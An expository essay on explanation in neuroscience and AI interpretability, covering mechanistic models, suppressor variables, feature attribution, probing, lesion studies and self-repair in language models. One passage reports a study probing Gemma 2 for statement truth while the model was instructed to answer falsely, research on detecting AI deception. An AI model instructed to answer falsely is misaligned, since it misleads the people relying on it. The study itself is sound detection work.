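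Craver reads the 1952 model as an incomplete sketch of a mechanism, in which "activation" and "inactivation" were filler terms for whatever made the conductances change. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, side with the philosopher Arnon Levy, who thinks Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular structure on purpose and were right to do so. A nerve fibre has an enormous number of channels, and each opens and closes abruptly, but the voltage depends on their total current, so an explanation of the pulse can use totals. Ohm's law, which the equations use, relates a current to a conductance and a voltage. It does not explain why the conductance changes, though some philosophers have located the explanation of the pulse in physical laws like this one.

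Craver and Levy seem to be right about different phenomena. The 1952 model identified the main causes of the pulse. Voltage changes the sodium and potassium conductances, which change the currents, which change the voltage. But the model only described how the conductances depend on voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley could calculate what would happen if the squid's surroundings contained less sodium, but not what a mutation in one subunit of a channel would do.

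### Explaining by showing what makes no difference

Levy still assumes that a good model describes a mechanism, even if only coarsely. The philosophers of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross argue that some good explanations do not describe a mechanism at all.

Chirimuuta's main example is normalization. Carandini and Heeger, in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, argue that the brain uses a set of standard computations again and again in different regions. In normalization, a cell's response is its own input divided by the summed input of a larger group of cells. In a simple version,

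Rⱼ = Dⱼ / (σ + Σ Dₖ)

where Dⱼ is the input that drives cell j, the sum runs over the group, and σ is a constant. Take two cells with inputs of 10 and 30, and let σ be 10. Their responses are 0.2 and 0.6. If the image becomes twice as bright and the inputs double, the responses rise only to 0.22 and 0.67, and one is still three times the other.

Researchers have found this pattern in the nervous systems of many animals, from insects to mammals, and different cellular processes can carry out the division. A detailed account of the process in one place would not explain why the same computation turns up in all of them. Chirimuuta thinks that information theory does explain it. Cells have a maximum firing rate, and dividing by the group's activity lets them signal relative differences over a huge range of inputs without reaching it. We can also use this explanation to work out what would happen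 under other conditions. For instance, the division would be much less useful in surroundings where light levels hardly varied.

Chirimuuta explains why a nervous system would benefit from normalization. Her explanation doesn't establish how any particular region performs it, or even that the region does so because of the benefit. A mechanist can accept her explanation and still require explanations of how a system works to satisfy 3M.

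Ross's example is harder to set aside, because it concerns how neurons behave rather than what that behaviour is for. In 1948 Hodgkin injected steady currents into single crab neurons and sorted them into classes. A class I neuron fires very slowly when the current is just strong enough to make it fire, and smoothly faster as the current increases. A class II neuron fires at a substantial rate as soon as the current is strong enough to make it fire. Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in rat, crustacean and many other neurons, including most of those in the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in molecular make-up. There are more than 100 distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

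Ross asks why such different cells behave alike. In 1986 the mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that a whole family of neuron models can be transformed into a single equation, the canonical model:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is a position on a circle, and each trip round the circle is one spike. The input is represented by r. When r is negative, θ stays constant at two points on the circle. One is the resting state, to which θ returns after a small push, and the other is the threshold for a spike. The two points merge when r reaches zero and disappear when r rises above it, and θ then circles for as long as r stays positive.

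Substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns the equation into dx/dt = x² + r, and integrating this gives a time of π/√r for one trip around the circle. The firing frequency is therefore √r/π. It rises smoothly from zero as r increases, as in a class I neuron, and raising r from 0.01 to 0.04 doubles it. Any model in which a resting point and a threshold point merge on a circle in this way belongs to the family, whatever channels it contains.

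According to Ross, the canonical model fails 3M because the input r comes from outside the neuron and θ represents the neuron's overall behaviour rather than any of its parts. Ross concedes that the equation by itself might only describe class I firing. But the explanation also includes the mathematical steps that derive the equation from each detailed model, because these steps show that the differences between the cells do not affect this behaviour. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls this a minimal model explanation. It explains why a pattern occurs in many different systems, rather than why it occurs in one. Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern elsewhere does nothing to explain the original phenomenon, but Ross replies that the similarity can itself be the phenomenon to be explained.

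### The mechanists' reply

Craver and Kaplan have since replied that their view never favoured detail for its own sake. They describe a phenomenon as a contrast, P rather than P′. Cao and Yamins quote their definition of a complete mechanism for such a contrast as "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to it, meaning the parts and activities within the system that contribute to P rather than P′. Suppose the contrast is that a neuron's firing rate starts near zero rather than jumping to a high value. If swapping one potassium channel for another does not affect this contrast, the channel's identity is not part of the explanation, and omitting it does not make a model worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also report that Craver denies being committed to the idea that more details are always better.

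The reply addresses the complaint about detail but does not show that θ corresponds to a part of the neuron. A mechanist could say that θ stands for a property of the whole membrane, namely its position in the cycle of rest, spike and recovery, since condition (a) allows properties as well as components. But if a summary of a system's state is enough, it is less clear why the phase difference between two fingers is not enough.

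A better defence of 3M starts from Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem being about equations. It applies to a living neuron only if the neuron's resting and threshold states merge in the required way. The firing rates alone are weak evidence of this, since the theorem is meant to explain them. Detailed models whose terms correspond to measured currents give better evidence, and those models satisfy 3M. They also include some details that affect a neuron's class but are missing from the canonical model. For example, adding a slow potassium current can turn a class I neuron into a class II neuron, so someone who wanted to change a neuron's class would have to know about that current.

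Ross seems right that showing which differences don't matter is part of explaining a shared behaviour, such as the same output from a family of circuits. But the demonstration relies on models that do describe mechanisms, and it does not identify the features that produce the behaviour in any one cell.

### Running the model, and mapping it as one animal maps to another

If a model may omit irrelevant detail, modellers have to decide which details are irrelevant. Cao and Yamins propose two tests for this and call the resulting version of the requirement 3M++.

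A model must be "runnable", meaning that it produces the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram of boxes and arrows fails this test. So would a model of vision that replaced each brain area with a single unit, because it could hardly recognise objects from the pixels of an image. Requiring new inputs excludes models that only summarise existing data. Modellers may still simplify a great deal. Cao and Yamins are content for now to treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold. This simplification has good support. Lynn (2025) found that models which capture a neuron's dependence on each input separately, and assume nothing about combinations of inputs, explain most of the variability in neuronal activity across several brain regions and species. Lynn calls these models "minimal"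 because they make few assumptions, which differs from Batterman's use of the term.

The model must also map to an animal by the same kind of transform that maps one animal to another. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so even a perfect model of one monkey's visual system would not match another's cell by cell. For the higher visual areas, Cao and Yamins provisionally use linear maps. Let rᵢ(x) be the response of neuron i in the target animal to an image x, and let sⱼ(x) be the response of neuron j in the same area of another animal. The assumption is that, for every image x,

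rᵢ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ(x)

with weights aⱼᵢ that do not depend on the image. If only one weight is nonzero, the neuron has a single counterpart in the other animal. If linear maps are what it takes to get from one animal to another, a model's units uⱼ should predict the neuron in the same way:

rᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ uⱼ(x)

The prediction need not be perfect. It has to be as good as a prediction from another animal.

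Cao and Yamins choose linear maps partly because neurons further along can do little more than sum their inputs, and a reversible linear map preserves whatever a weighted sum can extract. Some evidence also supports the choice: allowing for a linear map, the same area is much more similar across two monkeys than two different areas are within one monkey.

The mapping test excludes some accurate models. Other researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and its outputs were accurate for inputs it had not seen. But its layers do not correspond to seven stages inside the cell, and its units do not correspond to molecules. Describing both systems coarsely enough to make them correspond would leave out too much for the model to run. Cao and Yamins also rule out networks with one enormous layer. Such a network can in principle approximate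 any function that a deep network computes, but mapping it to a series of brain areas would take a very different transform from the one that maps one monkey's brain to another's. They conclude that some deep convolutional networks satisfy 3M++ as models of the ventral visual stream, although the match to recorded activity is imperfect.

### How much freedom the transform allows

A linear map can also relate systems with different mechanisms. For example, the feedforward and feedback networks with identical outputs predict each other perfectly through a linear map. Cao and Yamins also require that, after mapping, the model's states change over time as the target's do. The two networks meet this condition exactly, because one was constructed by applying the map to the other.

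A stricter class of transforms could rule out the feedback network as a model of the feedforward one. If animals matched cell by cell, the feedback network would fail because its cell 1 corresponds to a sum of two cells in the feedforward network. Cao and Yamins suspect that the right class is narrower than all linear maps, at least in some brain areas. For example, a linear map can change the proportion of units that respond to faces, but primate brains regularly have large groups of face-selective cells.

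The right class is something that researchers can investigate. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, a study whose team includes both Cao and Yamins, define it as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. They began with artificial "animals": copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear maps between the copies were only moderately accurate in the middle layers. The reason turned out to be the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. Before that step, the copies' activities were close to linearly related. A better transform therefore undoes the nonlinear function f, applies a linear map A and then applies f again:

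predicted response = f(A f⁻¹(response))

An approximate version of this transform also beat linear maps on recordings from 31 mice, while a method that matched individual neurons did worst. In human brain scans, the approximate transform was no better than a linear map, perhaps because each measurement averages over many neurons. The mouse results are therefore evidence against strict cell-by-cell matching, though they come from only 118 stimuli and a limited sample of neurons.

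Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. A model with many surplus features may predict the brain very well, because the map can ignore them, but the brain will not predict those features. Some of Dabholkar and Barak's student models had the same weakness. Mapping both ways would still not distinguish the feedforward and feedback networks. Thobani and colleagues suggest restricting which units a map may mix, since separately trained networks tend to develop units with similar responses, but they have not yet estimated this restricted class of maps.

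### What a running model shows

Cao and Yamins say that running a model helps guarantee that the features it retains are causally sufficient for the phenomenon. This is partly true. If a simulation made only of summing units and connections recognises objects in new photographs, then recognising those objects does not require individually timed spikes. Before such models existed, some neuroscientists thought spikes like these might be necessary.

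A working model shows only that all its features together are sufficient, and models include features that the brain lacks. A unit in a standard artificial network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which most neurons cannot do. If the network needs such units to succeed, the features it shares with the brain are not sufficient by themselves. A modeller can check this by restricting each unit to either exciting or inhibiting all its targets, retraining the network and seeing whether it still works. A working model also shows sufficiency only for the kinds of input it was tested on. A network that recognises objects in clear photographs may fail in fog, in which case it lacks whatever lets an animal cope with fog.

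Even if the shared features are sufficient, the animal may not use them. Prinz and colleagues found a lobster-like rhythm in several simulated circuits. Each circuit was sufficient for the rhythm, but they can't all be the mechanism in one lobster. Showing that a mechanism is sufficient shows only that it could produce the phenomenon.

The mapping requirement of 3M++ rules out some models, but usually on the basis of recorded responses to stimuli. If a model's units predict a neuron's responses, the animal's brain contains activity like the model's. This doesn't show whether that activity contributes to the behaviour, because the linear map has no term for the effect of silencing the neuron.

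Hodgkin and Huxley distinguished what could explain the action potential from what actually happens in the nerve. After solving their equations, they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability were sufficient to explain the action potential and the other phenomena they had calculated. They changed the sodium concentration around the squid's nerve fibre and found that the fibre actually uses sodium.

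## How do features that only correlate with the output come to look important?

Hodgkin and Huxley could change the sodium around a nerve fibre and measure how the current changed. Researchers who study the human brain can rarely make such a precise change. They often record from many places at once and train a decoder, a statistical model that predicts from the recordings what a person is seeing or doing. A linear decoder multiplies the activity in each recording channel by a weight and adds up the results. A channel can get a large weight, and so look important, even if its activity contains no information about what the decoder predicts.

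### A channel of pure noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels. Channel 1 records a signal s, such as the brain's response to a picture, plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves exactly s, so the best decoder has the weights w = (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1, although it carries no signal. Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor. It is not associated with the target, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from a variable that is.

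Suppose that s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.45 with the signal s, and channel 2 has a correlation of zero, yet together they recover the signal perfectly. The weights correctly specify how to extract the signal, but they are a poor guide to which channels contain it.

A suppressor can get a larger weight than the channel that carries the signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the average activity of channel 1, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Activity from before a stimulus can also act as a suppressor. A decoder that detects the response to the stimulus may subtract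 this earlier activity from the activity afterward, which gives the earlier period a large weight even though it contains no response.

Haufe and colleagues also give a correction. For a decoder with a single output ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the activation pattern is

a = Σₓw / var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels, which records how much each pair of channels varies together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the heartbeat example,

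Σₓ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]]

Σₓw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is a = (1, 0) and channel 2 gets zero. The correction also gives channel 2 zero in the example with correlated noise.

The correction worked well in a simulation with 64 channels, where the signal made up only 10% of the data. Activation patterns correlated with the true map of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, while the weights of three kinds of decoder correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76. Across 100 simulated datasets, all the decoders consistently gave large weights to an area that contained only a distractor, so a test of statistical significance would not have revealed the mistake. Forcing a decoder to use few channels did not solve the problem either.

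### What an activation pattern leaves open

An activation pattern shows where a signal appears, not what causes it. If we add a third channel, x₃ = s, from a region that receives a copy of the signal but does nothing with it, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 1), and this idle region looks as important as the one recorded by channel 1. Similarly, when two processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one also highlights the places where the other occurs. Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis cannot determine whether such a correlation comes from the organisation of the brain or the design of the experiment.

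If the decoder leaves some noise in its output, the channels that carry this noise also appear in the pattern. When researchers fit a decoder for a single target by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, so they could get the same pattern by examining the channels one at a time.

The brain might still use a channel that gets a zero. A later brain region might subtract channel 2's activity from channel 1's, as the decoder does. Channel 2 would then be a cause of what that region does, even though it contains no information about the signal.

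### Importance scores for trained networks

Artificial networks can use suppressors too. To find out what a trained network relies on, analysts often use feature attribution, which gives each input, such as a pixel, an importance score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists many popular methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For a linear model, some of these methods return the model's weights as the scores.

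One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's pressure is unusual. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is associated with age. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

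A method that gives channel 2 a high score is right about the decoder, but it would be wrong to infer that channel 2 has anything to do with the signal. If someone raises only the decoder's input for channel 2 by one, the output falls by one, so channel 2 is a cause of the output. If the heart beats harder and d rises by one, both channels rise by one and the output stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that people who diagnose models, look for scientific discoveries or choose treatments all need scores that imply an association with the target. They also warn against checking a method by deleting the features it ranks highly, because deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse too.

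Another way to check a method is to construct data whose relevant features are known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did this for linear problems and found that many popular methods performed poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the approach to nonlinear problems, using images with Tetris-like shapes hidden in noise, where the correct answer is the set of pixels in the shape. Smoothing the noise makes nearby background pixels correlate with pixels in the shape, so the background pixels become suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such benchmarks, reports that attribution methods tend to highlight these background pixels and score lower as a result.

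Feature attribution may have a bigger problem than suppressors. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a model that classified photographs of horses and cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and this became a well-known success for the approach. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods would highlight a watermark even if it didn't help distinguish the classes. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none.

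The networks trained on the uneven version learned to rely on the watermark. They scored 0.92 on similar photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the even version scored 0.89 on both. The importance scores hardly reflected this difference. Five popular methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in a test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative during training.

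A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the colour code inverted, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The new networks were just as accurate, but several methods now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

Some of the importance that the methods gave to an uninformative watermark could be accurate. A network trained without watermarks may still react to one, and a network trained on the even version may learn to subtract it. But this does not explain why the scores were so similar for networks that relied on the watermark and networks that did not. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and each method's default settings, so the methods may do better with other networks or settings.

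Others have tried to repair the methods. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) approximate a network near a given input with a linear model, then convert that model's weights into something like an activation pattern. Their method, PatternLocal, outperformed the alternatives on the XAI-TRIS images and highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels. They tuned the methods extensively on this benchmark, which is harder to do with real data because nobody knows which pixels should be highlighted. Even a method with a perfect score would only identify which pixels are associated with the target.

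### Decodable but not necessarily used

Decoding accuracy is easier to interpret than decoder weights. If a decoder can predict from one small patch of the brain whether a person is looking at an animal, that patch must contain some information about animals. But the rest of the brain may not use that information.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested whether information decoded from brain scans is linked to behaviour. The scans came from two experiments, each with 15 people who looked at pictures of objects. For each small brain region, the researchers trained a classifier to draw a boundary between the activity patterns for two categories, such as animate and inanimate objects. If the brain uses a similar boundary to categorise objects, then pictures whose patterns lie far from it should be easy to categorise,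 and people should respond to them quickly. Fifty other people categorised the same pictures online as fast as they could, and the researchers compared their reaction times with the distances from the boundary.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The table shows the number of voxels around which each distinction could be decoded, and the number around which distance from the boundary predicted reaction times.

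| Distinction | Decodable | Predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first experiment) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second experiment) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for both |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

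The animate–inanimate distinction could be decoded along the whole ventral visual stream and, in the second experiment, also in the prefrontal cortex. The activity that predicted reaction times was strongest towards the front of the ventral stream, with no evidence of it in the prefrontal cortex.

A zero in this table is weak evidence that the brain ignores the information. The test assumes that distance from the classifier's boundary measures the strength of the evidence. The brain may also combine activity from larger areas than the classifier did. People may look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" only when they find none, in which case the distances for inanimate objects would not predict reaction times. The people in the scanner were also doing an unrelated task, and the prefrontal cortex might behave differently when someone is categorising objects.

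The positive results also have more than one explanation. For example, large or colourful objects may be quicker to recognise and also lie further from the classifier's boundary. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of these methods, treats a correlation between a classifier's performance and people's performance as relatively weak evidence that the brain uses the information. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude only that the information is in a suitable format for the brain to use. They say that testing whether the brain does use it would take experiments that disturb the activity.

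### The same gap in language models

People who study language models call their decoders "probes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a successful probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property of interest, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

Hu and colleagues cite two studies on the gap between the information that can be decoded from a network and the information the network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained some networks on language tasks that required a property such as verb tense, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had found in a model and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality*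 (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a task depended on the information.

Later research has found the same gap in newer models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model had given the wrong answer. In one condition, a probe of the model's final layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover how a concept relates to its broader category in all four models tested. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions the probes found often had little influence on which word the model predicted.

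Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that reads from a model's activity whether a statement is true. The model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, was told to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

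The features high on both rankings had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for features high on both rankings and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's ranking. So the gap is probably real but smaller than the headline result suggests, and it comes from one model.

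### What correlations can establish

Sometimes the presence of information is all that matters. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a speech model poses a privacy problem if a probe can recover speakers' identities from it, whether or not the model uses them. Engineers building a device that lets a paralysed person communicate need an accurate decoder, but they don't need its weights to reveal anything about the brain.

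Correlations can also be evidence of causes when the researcher controls part of the experiment. If a researcher randomly chooses which picture a person sees, and a brain region's activity differs between pictures, then the pictures caused the difference, either directly or through other regions. But the researcher intervened only on the picture, so the experiment does not show that the region's activity causes the person's response.

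Combining two correlational methods can reveal more than either does alone. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, developed rules for doing this. According to Clark and colleagues, a decoder together with a separate test of each feature can distinguish four kinds of feature:

| | Associated with the target | Not associated with the target |
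|---|---|---|
| Decoder uses it | Informative feature in use | Suppressor |
| Decoder does not use it | Informative feature not in use | Neither informative nor a suppressor |

Correlations are also an easy way to choose what to test in an experiment. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a search through the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe that could use all of a layer's activity was perfectly accurate at every layer, so it did not narrow the search. A probe restricted to the single direction that separates images from text was informative only in roughly the first half of the layers. The researchers had to intervene to find that layer 5 had the largest effect. Similarly, when Tiwari and colleagues removed features chosen by both their activity and their alignment with the probe, 17.6% of the answers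 changed, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by alignment alone.

This kind of screening can discard a real cause. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks trained to count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network's activity that correspond to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the corresponding parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. An experimenter who tested only the parts with high probe accuracy would have missed the ones that affected the answer, so it is worth also testing some parts with low probe accuracy.

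## What does an intervention show, and when does it mislead?

Neuroscientists can rarely remove a brain's cells one at a time, and they have no complete account of the brain to check their conclusions against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided both problems by studying a computer chip, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the chip works, which engineers already know.

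### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385, or 11%, were each necessary for only one or two of the games. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

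This would be wrong, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Suppose that one transistor passes on the carry when the chip adds two binary digits that are both 1. In binary, 01 + 01 = 10, and without the carry the chip would get 00. But 01 + 10 = 11 involves no carry. If Donkey Kong needs the carry to start and the other two games don't, then removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong of the three. It would also stop any fourth game that needs the carry.

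On the interventionist account, the transistor is a cause of Donkey Kong's starting. Hu and colleagues say that a component has causal relevance if changing it changes the behaviour. They distinguish this from the component's causal role, which is what it does in producing the behaviour. In this example, the transistor's role is to pass on a carry, and removing the transistor does not reveal this.

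Recordings from the chip were no more informative. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as a neuron may respond to one feature of an image. Jonas and Kording showed five such transistors, none of which was directly involved in setting the brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. The test correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

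### Would a better experiment have worked?

The 6502 chip is a poor stand-in for a brain in several ways. A small team designed it over a few years, whereas brains evolved. A neuron typically has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor. The chip is also unusually fragile, since 44% of its transistors are indispensable, while most animals can lose single neurons without obvious harm. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has few parts, one type of component and no randomness, and experimenters can manipulate it without limit.

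This reply seems right but incomplete. If a method can't find the known structure of a simple system, researchers need some other reason to trust it on a complicated one. One possible reason is that each brain area might have one job, in which case removing an area would reveal more than removing a part of the chip that every program uses. Jonas and Kording doubt that brains are so neatly divided, but experiments on the chip can't show whether they're right.

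Critics could also blame the choice of experiment. Starting a game involves many operations, so it is hard to tell from a failure which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this, and suggest that the removals might have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For example, an experimenter could have the chip add pairs of single binary digits. Removing the carry transistor would spoil 1 + 1 but leave 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 unchanged. Someone who suspected that the transistor passes on a carry could have predicted this pattern, but someone who thought it was a Donkey Kong transistor would have had no basis for predicting which sums would fail.

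To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation they think it performs. They also recommend predicting where and when the effects of disturbing the component should appear, and which quantities will change and which will not.

A researcher who knew nothing of binary arithmetic would have no reason to look for a carry. Jonas and Kording think that the right hypothesis about a brain would be fairly easy to test, but that the number of possible hypotheses is enormous. It is also extremely difficult to find a task that makes an animal's brain perform only one operation.

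### Silencing a region and destroying it

Unlike the chip's transistors, neurons adjust when one of them is missing, so the effect of an intervention can depend on how soon afterward the experimenter measures it.

Zebra finches learn a courtship song and sing it much the same way each time. Researchers believe that a brain region called HVC generates the song's timing. Another region, Nif, sends excitatory input to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes of the injection, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird just starting to learn. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

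The researchers also permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were similar to those they sang before. Taken alone, the silencing experiment would suggest that Nif supplies part of the song, while the lesions would suggest that singing does not depend on Nif.

To find out what happens during the first two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity fell immediately and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during the song was back to normal by the third. Larger lesions changed HVC's activity more, which suggests that losing input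 from Nif caused the change, rather than the electric current used to make the lesions.

They explained the recovery with a model in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each exciting the next. Suppose a neuron needs 10 units of excitation to fire and gets 8 from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, so it does not fire and the song stops early. But neurons tend to adjust themselves to keep their firing rates steady (homeostasis). If the neuron's threshold falls from 10 to 7, the 8 units from the previous neuron are enough, and the song continues in the same order, which the chain determined all along.

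The model predicted that after a lesion, songs would slow down and stop early more often, and that both effects would fade. Otchy and colleagues observed all of this in the birds, although they cannot exclude other explanations of the recovery.

They call Nif's role in singing "permissive", meaning that HVC needs Nif's input to work normally at that moment, but the input contains no information essential to the song. An "instructive" region would supply information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif may well be instructive for something else, such as learning the song.

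Otchy and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill, but rats could still perform it after permanent lesions of a larger area. One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly under the drug but had no deficit ten days after the lesion. Neither the rats nor the birds had practised in the meantime, so they had not relearned their skills. The researchers did not record from the circuits downstream of the rats' motor cortex, so the explanation is less certain for rats.

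Permanent lesions can mislead. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two regions of the monkey brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Recovery after a single lesion therefore does not show that the region was unimportant, because the other region may have taken over its function.

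An experimenter can test for this kind of substitution by silencing the suspected substitute. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that silencing one side of a frontal region in mice impaired a movement, but the movement recovered as researchers repeated the silencing. Silencing the other side as well impaired it again.

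### Self-repair in language models

A language model also responds to damage, but within a single pass through the network and without learning. Its layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons. Every component adds its output to a running total. Later components read this total, and the model then converts it into a score for each possible next word. Analysts often "ablate" a head, which means they delete its output or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how much the scores change.

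Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on text like that used in training. They found that later components often make up for part of the loss of a head's effect. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. Some of it came from a step near the end that rescales the running total, and some from small sets of neurons in late layers.

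Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 4. A backup component may add 6 more to the score when the head is missing. Or another component may always subtract 0.6 for every unit the head adds, so the two together normally contribute 10 − 6 = 4, and without the head they contribute nothing. Ablating the head then raises the second component's contribution from −6 to zero, which looks like compensation even though the component still responds to the head's output in the same way.

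A single ablation may not distinguish a backup that switches on from an opposing effect that is always present, but gradually weakening the head's signal can. The backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, whereas the opposing effect would shrink linearly as the signal weakened.

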